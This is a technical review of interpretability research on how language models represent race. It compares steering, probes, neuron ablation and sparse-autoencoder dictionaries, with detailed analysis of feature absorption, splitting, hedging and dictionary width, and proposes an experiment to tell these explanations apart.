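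They then searched the last four MLP layers for neurons whose output pointed in a similar direction to each probe. In Llama, one neuron for the Asian group promoted "China" and "Beijing", and another promoted surnames such as Huang and Wang. From results like these, they conclude that models distribute race over many neurons rather than a few. But their method started from the 20 best-matching neurons, so it was likely to return several even if one would have been enough. A single direction can also span many neurons, as in the three-neuron example. And they left gender out of the analysis, so their results cannot show that race is unusual.

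The intervention by Hu and colleagues suggests, if anything, that race is localised. They asked each model to infer a patient's race from an indirect cue. Llama labelled 395 of 537 white patients as Asian, and Qwen made the same mistake 27 times. Mistral's most common error was labelling white patients as Black, which happened 16 times. They then took the neurons for the wrongly chosen group and set their activations to strongly negative values, five times their usual size. With the neurons from direct mentions, this corrected all of the misclassified samples in Qwen, about 80% in Llama and 75% in Mistral. Neurons from indirect mentions corrected fewer, even in Llama, where they had been more active.

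A small set of neurons was therefore enough to change most of these answers. However, neurons this late in the model that promote the word "Asian" may do little more than help write the label. Suppressing them could prevent the model from answering "Asian" without changing the information that led it to that answer. Testing whether the models still labelled Asian patients correctly would help check this, but Hu and colleagues report the effect only on errors.

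### One direction per layer

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, removed most racial bias from hiring decisions with far fewer dimensions. They tested larger models on real résumés, with added context such as a company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. In these settings, despite instructions not to discriminate, the models favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, by up to 12 percentage points in interview rates.

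Their correction uses one direction for race and one for gender at each layer. Each direction starts as a difference vector, like the one in the mortgage study. They computed it from a synthetic dataset of short decision scenarios, divided each coordinate by its standard deviation and scaled the result to length 1. At every layer and token, they then changed the activation v as follows, once for race and once for gender:

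v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u

Here u is the direction, ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far the activation extends along it, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If one group averages 98 along u and the other averages 102, every activation's value along u becomes 100. Setting the value to zero would also remove the difference, but it would shift every activation by about 100. In early tests, zeroing badly damaged the Gemma 3 models, possibly because their activations are unusually large.

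Moving activations to the midpoint brought the gaps below 2.5 percentage points in every setting, and usually below 1. It also worked when the only racial cue was a college, such as Howard or Morehouse for Black candidates and Georgetown or Emory for white ones, even though the directions came from a different dataset. This was much better transfer than Nguyen and Tan found. One direction per layer was enough to make both the race and gender gaps small, so by this measure race takes up no more dimensions than gender.

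One of the four models was Gemma-3-12B, the main model in the mortgage study. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 73.2% to 69.5%, the largest drop of the four. Its acceptance rate in the realistic setting rose by 13.5 points, from 53.5% to 67.0%. If the groups are the same size, closing a 12-point gap by raising the less favoured group to the level of the other adds only about 6 points to the average, so the edit must have changed something besides the racial and gender gaps.

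### Why removing race may take less than reproducing it

A 500-dimensional race subspace and a single race direction are compatible, partly because the two studies edited different places in the model. Nguyen and Tan changed one layer at the last token, so attention in later layers could still retrieve information about the name from earlier in the prompt. Karvonen and Marks prevented this by editing every token at every layer, using 48 race directions in Gemma-3-12B, one per layer. Their result is evidence that race needs few dimensions at any one place, but it doesn't show how many layers and tokens carry it.

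They also used a less strict measure of bias. The gap in interview rates counts only the net difference between groups, whereas Nguyen and Tan's score counts every set of qualifications for which the decisions differ. In the mortgage study, for example, some decisions differed within pairs, but these differences nearly cancelled out in the approval totals.

Even with the same edits and the same measure, imitating a change of name is harder than removing a racial gap. Suppose a name affects the decision along two directions. The first lowers the score of every applicant with a Black-associated name by 2 points. The second raises the score by 1 point for half the names in each group and lowers it by 1 point for the other half. Removing the first direction closes the racial gap, but predicting what happens to a borderline applicant when "Connor" becomes "Lakesha" requires copying both directions.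 Any further effects that average out within each group would also have to be copied, though removing the first direction would still close the gap.

Nguyen and Tan saw this difference in their results. When they applied the subspace from hiring to admissions decisions, interchange accuracy was close to chance, but averaging inside the same subspace still lowered the bias score from 11.91 to 8.32. They point out that disturbing part of the race information can be enough to reduce bias, whereas a successful swap has to produce an activation the model can still use normally.

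In an exploratory analysis, Karvonen and Marks also applied dictionaries to their hiring task. They ranked latents from about a quarter of the way through each model by their estimated effect on the yes-or-no decision. They found latents related to race or gender, which seemed more common in models that later showed more bias in realistic settings. They warn that they had few models and many ways to run the analysis, and they do not separate race from gender. Still, they found some trace in the dictionaries of a bias that they could remove with one direction per layer, at least when they searched by effect on the decision.

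## When does a distributed encoding defeat a feature dictionary?

A dictionary can miss an attribute that the model represents and uses. According to Li and colleagues, sparse autoencoders assume that each feature is a single direction, that the model adds features together, and that only a few features are present at once. An attribute that breaks one of these assumptions may not get its own latent. An attribute that fits them all can still be too weak, or too closely tied to other features, for a search to find. Researchers have demonstrated several such failures in real language models for attributes such as spelling, dates and the order of names, but the failures are still mostly hypothetical for race.

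### A small shift in many latents

The dispersion explanation is easiest to assess with numbers. Suppose two groups of applications differ by 2 standard deviations in total, and n latents share the difference equally. If the latents vary independently of one another, the squares of their shifts add up to 2², so each latent shifts by:

d = 2/√n

If the strengths also follow normal distributions with equal spread, one latent's AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Summing the n latents restores the full separation, because the total shift and the random variation both grow in proportion to √n. With 1,500 prompts per group, the two groups' averages differ by z = d·√750 standard errors.

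| Latents sharing the difference (n) | Shift in each (standard deviations) | AUROC of one latent | AUROC of all n together | z for one latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 55 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 13.7 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 5.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.55 |

If race is encoded across 100 latents, none predicts it much better than chance, but a statistical test would still detect most of them. Each would have a z of around 5.5, and a search through 16,384 latents requires about 4.7 to keep the risk of any false positive near 5%. The researcher would find dozens of latents with small but significant racial differences, and the text that activates them might be about loans, counties or formatting. Tripathy and Buckmann reported something similar, though several other failures would produce the same kind of list. If race is encoded across 10,000 latents,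 each would have a z of around 0.55, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

The mortgage applications came in pairs, and comparing the two versions within each pair makes small shifts easier to detect. If a latent's strengths for the two versions correlate at r, pairing multiplies z by 1/√(1 − r). At r = 0.99 that is a factor of 10, which would raise the 0.55 in the last row to 5.5. The controls in the mortgage regression should have provided some of this benefit, since both versions of an application share them. Pairing doesn't change the AUROC, however, so a latent that shifts by 0.02 standard deviations is still almost useless for inferring one applicant's race, even if the shift is certainly real.

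The 1,500 prompts per group also provide less evidence than 1,500 different names would, because each group has only 15 names. If a latent responds to a quirk of one name, adding more applications with the same names won't average that out.

Assuming that latents are normally distributed also makes extreme dispersion look more plausible than it is, because most real latents are zero most of the time. If only about 50 latents are active at each token, no application could spread its racial signal over thousands of them. Race could involve hundreds of latents only if different applications used different ones.

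Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, found this kind of division in GPT-2 Small. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Dictionaries trained on these sentences consistently split a two-valued attribute, whether the repeated name comes first or second, into many latents, often ten or more. None of these latents had a clear meaning, and each was active on a small subset of the sentences that hardly overlapped with the others. The splits were more alike across training runs with different random seeds or data than chance would explain, so random variation in training was not the only cause.

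Suppose ten latents each activated for a different tenth of one racial group and never for the other group. Each would have an AUROC of only 0.55, so a search for one latent that predicts race would fail, even though all ten together would separate the groups perfectly.

There is no direct evidence that dictionaries split race like this. The racial gap that remained after ablation in the clinical study is consistent with such splitting, but has other possible explanations.

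### A shift that stays below the threshold

A single latent can also miss a racial difference completely. For example, a JumpReLU latent that points along the race direction might have a threshold of 2, with a raw value of 1.0 for white-associated names and 1.6 for Black-associated names. Both values are below the threshold, so the latent's strength is 0 for every application and its AUROC is 0.5, even though the raw values separate the groups perfectly.

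A hospital note containing the term "African-American" might give the same latent a raw value of 6, well above the threshold. The latent would then clearly appear to encode race in hospital notes but would not activate on mortgage applications. This is one way a search could succeed in one study and fail in the other even if the encoding of race is not dispersed.

Steering could also switch such a latent on. Adding α times the average difference raises its raw value by 0.6α, so for an application with a white-associated name, that value would cross the threshold once α passed about 1.7, far below the largest α that Tripathy and Buckmann used. But their regression used latent strengths without steering, so it could not have detected a shift that stayed below the threshold.

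A threshold hides a difference only when the latent is inactive for both groups. If the raw values were 5.0 and 5.6 instead, the full 0.6 difference would appear in the strengths. Thresholds are therefore most likely to hide race when its signal is weak and falls mainly on latents that are otherwise inactive.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked in Gemma-2-2B's Gemma Scope dictionaries for latents that identify a word's first letter. In dictionaries with a low L0, these latents were usually right when they activated but missed many words, while in those with a high L0 they caught more words but made more false identifications. Thresholds could help explain this pattern. No latent classified the letters as well as a probe on the original activations. A race latent in a very sparse dictionary could likewise respond to a few obvious cues and miss the rest.

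### An attribute in the reconstruction error

When no latent picks up a difference, it ends up in the reconstruction error. If this error were only noise, a dictionary would be unlikely to lose anything systematic there. But suppose the model represents race along a direction u of length 1, and no latent covers any part of that direction. The error then contains the activation's whole component along u:

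error = (x·u)u + other errors

Here x·u measures how far the activation x extends along u. The first term is a linear function of x, so a linear regression should be able to predict it from x.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) ran regressions of this kind on dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. The regressions predicted about half of the error vector, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% depending on the dictionary. They predicted the size of the error better, explaining 70% to 95% of its variation. The paper interprets these results as a sign that dictionaries mostly fail to learn some large subspaces of the activations.

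They then split the error into the part that the regression could predict and the part that it could not, and trained a new dictionary on each. They did this on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, where Ahsan and Wallace later found a Black latent. The dictionary trained on the unpredictable part reconstructed its input less well, and its latents were harder to interpret. This suggests that more of the features that the original dictionary missed are in the predictable part, as one would expect of features that correspond to directions. Both parts affected the model's text predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

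Makelov and colleagues show that a dictionary can have latents for one attribute and hardly any for another in the same activation. In their sentences about Mary and John, one attention head used both the repeated name and the other name to produce its output. Removing information about either name changed the model's preference for the right answer by a similar amount. But with 8,192 latents and the best sparsity setting, the dictionary had reasonably reliable latents for 85% of names when they were not repeated and only 10% when they were.

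The vectors for the repeated names were a little shorter. When Makelov and colleagues subtracted part of the stronger signal from the activations, the dictionaries found more of the names they had missed. A slightly stronger attribute in the same activation can therefore cause a dictionary to miss one that affects the answer.

A dictionary may similarly neglect race in a mortgage application, because the average difference between the two groups is so small. The experiment with names makes this more plausible but doesn't show that it happened, and neither the mortgage study nor the clinical one reports how much racial information its dictionaries left in the error.

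### Attributes that need several dimensions

A model may also represent an attribute in a shape that no single direction can capture. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its axes divides it into simpler parts. A feature can be reducible because its parts vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or because they never occur together, as with breeds of dog.

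Days of the week came closer to being irreducible. GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange them in a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. Engels and colleagues also found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use circles like this to do arithmetic with days and months.

Two latents could span the plane that contains the circle, but both would have to be active for almost every day, for a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A dictionary with a separate latent for each part of the circle can represent most days with one active latent, for a penalty of λ. The sparsity penalty therefore favors dictionaries that use many latents for one attribute.

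Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three outcomes for such shapes, which they call manifolds:

- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of latents reproduces the whole shape.
- **Shattering:** the latents divide the shape into pieces that hardly overlap.
- **Dilution:** many partly redundant latents overlap, and no small group reproduces the shape.

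Shattering would not necessarily hide an attribute. If each day of the week had its own latent, a researcher could still recognise all seven. Dilution is harder to spot, and Bhalla and colleagues mostly found dilution in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained five types of sparse autoencoder on one layer and examined attributes such as age, temperature, colour and the year. For each attribute, they picked the most useful latents one at a time and measured how well the group reproduced the attribute's shape. The reconstruction kept improving well after the latents outnumbered the shape's dimensions. Some of the latents for the year responded to the last digit, activating once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

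Race fits this description less well than years do. Racial groups have no natural order, and if a model treats them as separate categories, like breeds of dog, each group could have its own latent. The comparison in the mortgage study is simpler still, because the difference between two averages is always a single vector. But a graded property, such as how strongly a name suggests a group, could still follow a curve.

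There is better evidence that models encode different racial cues in different directions, since the probes that Hu, Li and Gao trained on direct and indirect cues learned different ones. Even so, a dictionary could have a latent for each kind of cue. Karvonen and Marks also removed most of the racial gap in hiring using only one direction per layer, so any further dimensions contributed little to the average gap.

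If a dictionary did dilute race, researchers would have to look for a group of latents. Li and colleagues found that latents which activate in the same passages of text also tend to point in similar directions, and they question whether a single latent is always the right unit to study. At a finer scale, though, direction can be a poor guide. When Bhalla and colleagues compared latents for colours, days and temperature, similarity of direction failed to sort them into the right groups, while patterns of activation worked much better. To find groups without labels, they fitted a model borrowed from physics, known as an Ising model:

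p(s) ∝ exp(Σ_{i<j} J_ij s_i s_j + Σ_i h_i s_i)

Each s_i is +1 if latent i is active and −1 if it is not, and h_i accounts for how often that latent is active overall. J_ij is positive when two latents tend to be active together and negative when one tends to exclude the other. Strong values of either sign suggest that two latents belong to the same shape. Negative values can indicate this because two latents for different parts of a circle may never be active at once. The method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, but Bhalla and colleagues warn that this way of recovering shapes is unreliable, because many latents respond to more than one thing.

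Curved attributes could also keep race out of a dictionary indirectly, by using up its latents. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a budget, in which the dictionary assigns n_i latents to feature i so as to minimise:

Σ_i p_i L_i(n_i)

Here p_i is how often feature i occurs, and L_i is the loss that remains when it has n_i latents. A feature that is either present or absent needs only one latent, but each extra latent may slightly reduce the loss on a curved feature. If the curved feature is very common, these small gains can outweigh the benefit of giving a rare feature its first latent. In one simulation, a single curved feature took up so many latents that a dictionary of 100 million learned only 3 million features.

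Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real dictionaries behave like this. The result depends on the shape of the curved features, and in their experiments the effect disappeared when the points also varied in distance from the centre. A feature for racially associated names might be rare enough in ordinary text to be missed in this way, but their model gives no reason to think that race is especially vulnerable.

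### Absorption into specific latents

Even if a dictionary has a general latent for an attribute, that latent may fail to activate when the attribute is present. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. It occurs when one feature always comes with another, more general one.

Suppose a model has a feature for Black-associated names and another for the name "Lakesha", in directions g and s at right angles, each of length 1. The name always brings the general feature with it, so both are present at strength 1 and the activation contains g + s. With one latent for each feature, the dictionary needs two active latents to reproduce this, at a cost of 2λ. It can get the same result with one latent that points along (g + s)/√2 and has a strength of √2:

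√2 · (g + s)/√2 = g + s

The reconstruction is still perfect, but the loss has fallen to λ. The general latent can now stay inactive on "Lakesha" while still activating on names that have no latent of their own. It would look like a reliable latent for Black-associated names, because the passages that activate it most strongly would not include the names it misses.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption in a toy dictionary with four latents and four features. When the features occurred independently, each got its own latent. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the general latent stopped activating in those cases, and the specific latent encoded the general latent's direction as well as its own. They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this set-up.

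They found the same thing in a 16k dictionary for Gemma-2-2B. One latent at layer 3 activates on most words that start with S, but not on "short". A second latent, which activates on forms of "short", supplies the missing "starts with S" information. Its direction contains only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the first latent's, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount.

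Ablating the "short" latent while the model was identifying the word's first letter had a far larger effect than ablating any other latent. Repeating the ablation with the "starts with S" component removed from the latent's direction had no significant effect. The model had therefore been relying on spelling information inside a latent that appears to be about one word.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, and it was more common in wider and sparser ones. They consider their measure conservative because it counts only cases in which the general latent does not activate at all and one other latent clearly takes its place.

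If race behaved the same way in the mortgage study, each of the 15 Black-associated names could have its own latent. With names used equally often, each latent would activate on one fifteenth of the group's applications and on none of the other group's, giving an AUROC of about 0.53. A latent with a strength of 15 on its own name would have an average difference of only 1, so it could rank below many latents unrelated to names. A researcher who noticed it would probably label it as a latent for one first name and investigate no further, even though the 15 latents together would separate the two groups perfectly.

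Spelling is unusually prone to absorption because "short" always starts with S. A name such as "Jordan" suggests different groups in different contexts, so a latent for the name could not always replace a latent for race. Absorption by names is also more likely at the name itself than at the last token, where the mortgage search apparently looked. It could happen at the last token only if the model still represented the particular name there, and not just general information about the applicant.

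The Black latents in the clinical study could have similar gaps. Ahsan and Wallace show passages that strongly activate these latents, but such passages can't reveal mentions of race that don't activate them. Chanin and colleagues find such gaps by looking for words that a probe classifies correctly but that don't activate the general latent. The same check on hospital notes that state a patient's race would show whether more specific latents had absorbed some of the cases.

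## Would a wider dictionary find race features?

According to the width explanation, the mortgage search failed because dictionaries with 16,384 latents were too small to include one for race. Tripathy and Buckmann warn that audits based on sparse autoencoders may give a false sense of security if researchers cannot trace concepts like race to single latents. If width was the only problem, their warning applies only to small dictionaries, and an auditor could fix the problem by downloading a larger one.

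### Rare features and weak features

Training gives latents to the features that lower the loss most. Suppose a feature occurs in a share p of activations, always at strength s, along a direction that no existing latent covers. A latent for it removes s² of squared error each time the feature occurs and adds λ to the sparsity penalty, so on average it lowers the loss by:

gain = p·(s² − λ)

With λ = 1, a feature of strength 3 has a gain of 0.0008 if it occurs once in 10,000 activations, and a thousandth of that if it occurs once in 10 million. A narrow dictionary will leave out the rarer feature, while a wider one may have a latent for it. But a feature of strength 0.5 has a negative gain however often it occurs, so adding latents doesn't help, though lowering the penalty does, by letting more latents be active at once (a higher L0).

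The Gemma 3 dictionaries are trained to a target L0 rather than with a fixed λ, so the effective penalty for activating a latent depends on which other latents could fill the few active slots. As a rough rule, greater width still helps mainly with rare features, and higher L0 with weak ones.

Templeton and colleagues tested how a concept's rarity affects whether a dictionary has a latent for it, using three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. The larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts, and the cut-off frequency was roughly one over the number of working latents. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion working latents.

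Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it never activated over a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of latents were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest dictionary was 32 times wider than the smallest but had only 11 times as many live latents, about 12 million.

### Common terms and rare names

If the rule carries over to Gemma, a 16k dictionary should have latents for concepts that occur at least once in about 16,000 tokens, and a dictionary with a million latents should include concepts as rare as one in a million tokens. Explicit racial terms are common in American text, and 16k dictionaries for Gemma 2 already include latents for "African-American".

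First names are much rarer. If "Lakesha" occurs once in 50 million tokens (an invented figure), a dictionary would need about 50 million working latents to have one for the name, nearly fifty times as many as the widest Gemma 3 dictionary has. That latent would probably also count as dead in a sample of 10 million tokens, because the name would usually not appear in it.

The mortgage search could have used a latent for Black-associated names in general instead of one for "Lakesha" alone. The general feature would occur whenever any of those names did. If there were 2,000 of them, each as rare as "Lakesha" in this example, one would appear every 25,000 tokens. That is slightly too rare for a 16k dictionary but easily common enough for a 64k one. So the width explanation is plausible if the model groups these names under one feature, and much less so if it treats each name separately.

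Counting names is only a rough guide to the last token of a mortgage prompt, where no name is present. Whether a dictionary learns a race feature there depends on how often the model carries information about a person's race forward to later text, and how strong that signal is. The signal may be common but weak. At layer 24, the average difference between the two groups had a squared length about 0.01% of the activation's. If 50 active latents shared the whole activation equally, each would account for 2%, or 200 times as much. This comparison overstates the gap, because the decoder's learned offset reproduces whatever all activations have in common. It still suggests that a higher L0 might matter more than a greater width.

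### Splitting

Extra latents can also make a concept harder to find. McDougall and colleagues describe feature splitting, in which a general feature in a small dictionary becomes several more specific features in a wider one.

Suppose a latent in a 16k dictionary activates on 60% of applications with Black-associated names and on none of the others. Its AUROC is 0.80, which would be hard to overlook. In a wider dictionary, four latents might replace it, each active on a different quarter of those applications. Each would activate on 15% of applications with Black-associated names and have an AUROC of 0.575. The difference in its average activation between the groups would also be about a quarter as large, so it would rank lower in a search like the one in the mortgage study. Together, the four would separate the groups exactly as well as the original latent.

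Splitting differs from absorption, which leaves the general latent in place but with gaps, though wider dictionaries are more prone to both.

The clinical study is a good place to look for splitting because it has a known race latent to follow. Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries of several widths at the same point in Gemma 2 for this kind of comparison. Public dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, where Ahsan and Wallace found a Black latent, range from 16k to at least 524k latents. Running the same hospital notes through all of them would show whether the latent splits, perhaps into separate latents for stated race, pregnancy complications and gunshot wounds.

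### Hedging

Narrow dictionaries have a different problem, called feature hedging. When two features often occur together and the dictionary has a latent for only one of them, training mixes some of the missing feature into that latent.

Suppose a model represents a neighbourhood and a race cue along perpendicular directions n and r, each of length 1. The race cue is present in half of the texts that mention the neighbourhood. The dictionary has one latent, which activates at strength 1 whenever the neighbourhood appears. If the latent's direction is n, the squared error is 0 when the race cue is absent and 1 when it is present, or 0.5 on average. If its direction is n + 0.5r, the reconstruction is off by half of r whether or not the cue is present. The squared error is then always 0.25, so mixing the two features halves the average error.

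The passages that activate this latent would all be about a place, so a researcher would label it as a place. If race also accompanied other features that had latents, such as occupations or illnesses, each of those latents could pick up a little of the race direction. The search would then find many latents with a small racial difference and no racial meaning, as the dispersion explanation predicts. But the model itself would have a single race direction, which the dictionary would have spread across those latents because it had no room for a separate race latent. A researcher could then mistake this effect of a narrow dictionary for a property of the model.

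Hedging might also have contributed to the Black latents in the clinical study, which activated on cocaine and gunshot wounds as well as on stated race. It can't fully explain them, because the models also made these associations in their own writing. But a 16k dictionary could have merged features that the model represents separately, and intervening on the merged latent would then change both.

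Adding latents reduces hedging but tends to increase splitting, so no width is best for every concept. McDougall and colleagues used Matryoshka training, in which successively larger portions of a dictionary must each reconstruct the activation on their own. The smallest portion must do this with few latents, which encourages it to learn general concepts, and the larger portions can add detail. McDougall and colleagues list whether this resolves splitting as an open problem. The smallest portion could also be prone to hedging, because it is itself a narrow dictionary.

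### What researchers gain from more width

If 16k dictionaries perform poorly mainly because they lack concepts, a classifier limited to one latent should do much better with a wider dictionary. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* reports one-latent accuracy at different widths for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over 113 classification tasks. Going from 16k to 524k latents raised accuracy by only about 0.6 percentage points for each of two standard designs. Accuracy with the paper's own method, BeFOND, rose from 77.1% to 78.9%.

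A lack of training data probably doesn't explain why the standard designs gained so little. They were trained on only 50 million tokens, but the 524k dictionary from Lieberum and colleagues was trained on 8 billion and scored 77.35%, almost the same as the better of the two standard designs.

Standard training may waste some of a wider dictionary's extra latents. In each step, the average correction to a latent's direction is proportional to how often its feature occurs, so the dictionary learns rare features slowly even when it has latents to spare. BeFOND compensates for this, and it also repeatedly adjusts the latents in light of one another, so that one becomes less active once another has accounted for the same evidence. BeFOND's larger gain suggests that a wide dictionary's value depends partly on how researchers train it, although the Gemma experiment does not isolate which change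 helped.

An average over 113 tasks could hide a large improvement on a few rare concepts. If three tasks improved by about 23 points each and the other 110 did not change, the average would still rise by 0.6. Race could be one of the few concepts that benefit. The result is mainly evidence against the idea that 16k dictionaries generally miss concepts that wider dictionaries represent with single latents.

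### The dictionaries available for the mortgage model

The full list of residual stream dictionaries that McDougall and colleagues released for Gemma-3-12B shows how many ways there were to test the width explanation:

| Layers | Widths | Target L0 |
|---|---|---|
| 12, 24, 31 and 41 | 16k, 64k, 256k and about 1 million | 10, 50 and 150 |
| All layers | 16k and 256k | 10 and 100 |

The first row gives 12 combinations at each of the four layers in the mortgage study, or 48 dictionaries in all. McDougall and colleagues also made a version of each dictionary for the instruction-tuned model by training the original dictionary further on chat prompts and the model's replies.

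The release also includes crosscoders for the same four layers, in widths from 64k to about 1 million. A crosscoder uses one set of latents for several layers, so it could find a race feature that the model builds up across them.

Checking whether a result holds in wider dictionaries is practical even for larger models. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), which tests whether ready-made labels for latents hold up across languages, scripts and rewordings, mainly uses 16k dictionaries with an L0 between 10 and 20 for Gemma-3-27B. It repeats the analysis with other widths and L0 values and reports that the main pattern holds. This result doesn't concern race, but the study provides a precedent for using 16k dictionaries.

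### Different seeds, different latents

Even two dictionaries of the same width for the same model can have quite different latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries that differed only in the random seed, which sets their starting weights. They paired each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other, choosing the pairs to maximize overall similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees or less.

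Two dictionaries trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with different random seeds, each with about 131,000 latents, shared only 30% of their latents. For Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, two dictionaries of about 32,000 latents shared 42%. Across nine seeds for that model, about 35% of latents still appeared in only one dictionary. Many of these latents had clear meanings, so a single dictionary can lack an interpretable latent that another has.

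Wider dictionaries overlapped less. Latents that activated very rarely also tended to appear in only one dictionary, so finding a latent for an uncommon group of names might depend especially on luck.

If a race latent had a 30% chance of appearing in a given dictionary, a search of one dictionary would miss it 70% of the time, and searches of four independent dictionaries would all miss it 24% of the time. The mortgage study searched four dictionaries, one per layer, but they may not have been independent. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every dictionary in the first Gemma Scope release started from the same seed, and the second release may have followed the same practice. The second release does include extra seeds for one combination of width and L0 at the four layers, so researchers could check whether other seeds find a race latent there.

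The 30% figure probably exaggerates the risk, because a search for race can use any latent that tracks race, even if that latent differs between dictionaries. In the tests on Gemma-2-2B, the average single-latent accuracy of the better standard design at 524k varied by about 0.2 percentage points between seeds. If the 113 tasks varied independently, that would correspond to about 2 points for a typical task. A few concepts could vary much more, but most seem to have a latent of similar quality in every dictionary.

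*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast for training data. It compares Gemma-2-2B dictionaries trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. The share of closely matching latents rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million, but single-latent accuracy hardly changed.

Ghosh and colleagues describe earlier work that offers a reason. Latents that vary with the seed tend to occupy the same small subspaces each time, so different dictionaries may divide the same information along different axes. For example, a race direction might lie exactly along one of two perpendicular latents in one dictionary. If another dictionary has both latents rotated by 45 degrees within the same plane, the race direction's component along each is about 0.71 of its length. Race would look localised in the first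 dictionary and shared between two latents in the second, even though the model was the same.

### A test that separates the explanations

One experiment could distinguish the dispersion and width explanations from a loss of race in the reconstruction error. It would use the same mortgage prompts, layer and token position throughout, vary the width from 16k to a million, and take three measurements at each width:

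- the AUROC of the best single latent
- the number of latents a probe needs to predict race as well as a probe on the raw activations does
- the share of the difference vector μ that the dictionary reproduces

The last of these needs no probe. Let Δ_j be the average strength of latent j for Black-associated names minus its average strength for white-associated names, and let w_j be its direction. The decoder's offset cancels in the subtraction, so the dictionary's version of the difference vector is:

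μ̂ = Σ_j Δ_j w_j

The share it reproduces is:

1 − ‖μ − μ̂‖² / ‖μ‖²

In the three-neuron example, μ is (2, 2, 1). If a dictionary reproduces it as (1, 1, 0.5), the error has half the length of μ and a quarter of its squared length, so the share is 0.75. The share is 0 if the dictionary reproduces none of μ, and negative if it shifts the activations the wrong way.

Tripathy and Buckmann already have nearly everything they need to calculate this for their 16k dictionaries. If their regressions included every pair of applications, the race coefficients b_j equal Δ_j. Multiplying each coefficient by its decoder direction and adding the results would give μ̂.

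The probes need more care because the study has only 15 names per group. A probe could learn the names themselves, so researchers should choose latents and train probes on some names and test them on others. This matters more in wide dictionaries. Suppose they set aside five names per group for testing, and each latent ranked the other 20 at random. One latent would have a 1 in 184,756 chance of ranking all ten Black-associated names above all ten white-associated ones. A 16k dictionary would rarely contain such a latent, but a dictionary with a million would contain five or six. (Real latents are mostly inactive, so the number should be lower.)

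If even the raw probe fails on new names, the activations at that position may contain information about particular names but no general, easily readable signal of race. None of the explanations would then be needed for the missing race latent. If the raw probe succeeds, they predict different patterns:

| Explanation | Best single latent | Latents needed to match the raw probe | Share of μ reproduced |
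|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion in the model | Weak at every width | Many at every width | High at every width |
| Too few latents | Weak at 16k, strong in a wider dictionary | Few once the dictionary is wide enough | Rises with width if race was missing at 16k |
| Signal lost in the reconstruction error at every width | Weak at every width | Even all of them fall short | Low at every width |
| Faulty ranking or labels in the original search | Strong at 16k | Few at 16k | High at 16k |

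Repeating the measurements with different L0 targets would help explain a low share of μ. If the share stays low as width increases but rises with L0, the signal is probably too weak for the sparser dictionaries to capture. Repeating the measurements with the extra seeds would show how much of any change between widths is due to chance.

Hedging would look like dispersion at 16k, with many slightly shifted latents and perhaps a fairly high share of μ, but a wide enough dictionary should gather the signal into fewer latents. With splitting, the best latent would weaken as the dictionary widened, and more latents would be needed. Both could affect the same concept. The best race latent might be weak at 16k because the dictionary had merged race with other features, strongest at 64k, and weak again at a million because it had split into latents for particular groups of names. A search only at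 16k or only at a million would then miss the strong latent.

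## What does steering reveal that a dictionary search does not?

Localist methods explain a model by assigning concepts to single units. Based on their two results, Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that localist methods such as sparse autoencoders may miss distributed representations that intervention-based methods such as steering can detect. On this view, an auditor who wants to know whether a model carries racial information should steer the model, because a dictionary search may find nothing even when the information is there.

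### Labels and interventions

The steering experiment and the dictionary search differ in two ways. Tripathy and Buckmann built the difference vector μ from prompts they had sorted by race, whereas the dictionaries were trained without racial labels. They also tested μ by using it to change the model's activations, but they tested the dictionary latents only by measuring how they varied.

| | Measure how it varies with race | Change it and watch the decision |
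|---|---|---|
| Direction built from race labels | Length of μ at each layer | Steering with μ |
| Latent learned without labels | Regression of each latent on race | Not done |

They draw their lesson by comparing the top right cell with the bottom left one, so steering may have succeeded because of the labels, the intervention or both. Sparse autoencoders can also be used to fill the empty cell. Ahsan and Wallace steered with single latents and ablated them, and *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) treats difference vectors and dictionary directions as two sources of vectors for the same operation. Grant, Han and colleagues note in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) that researchers who use sparse autoencoders often rely on interventions to judge whether their latents are meaningful.

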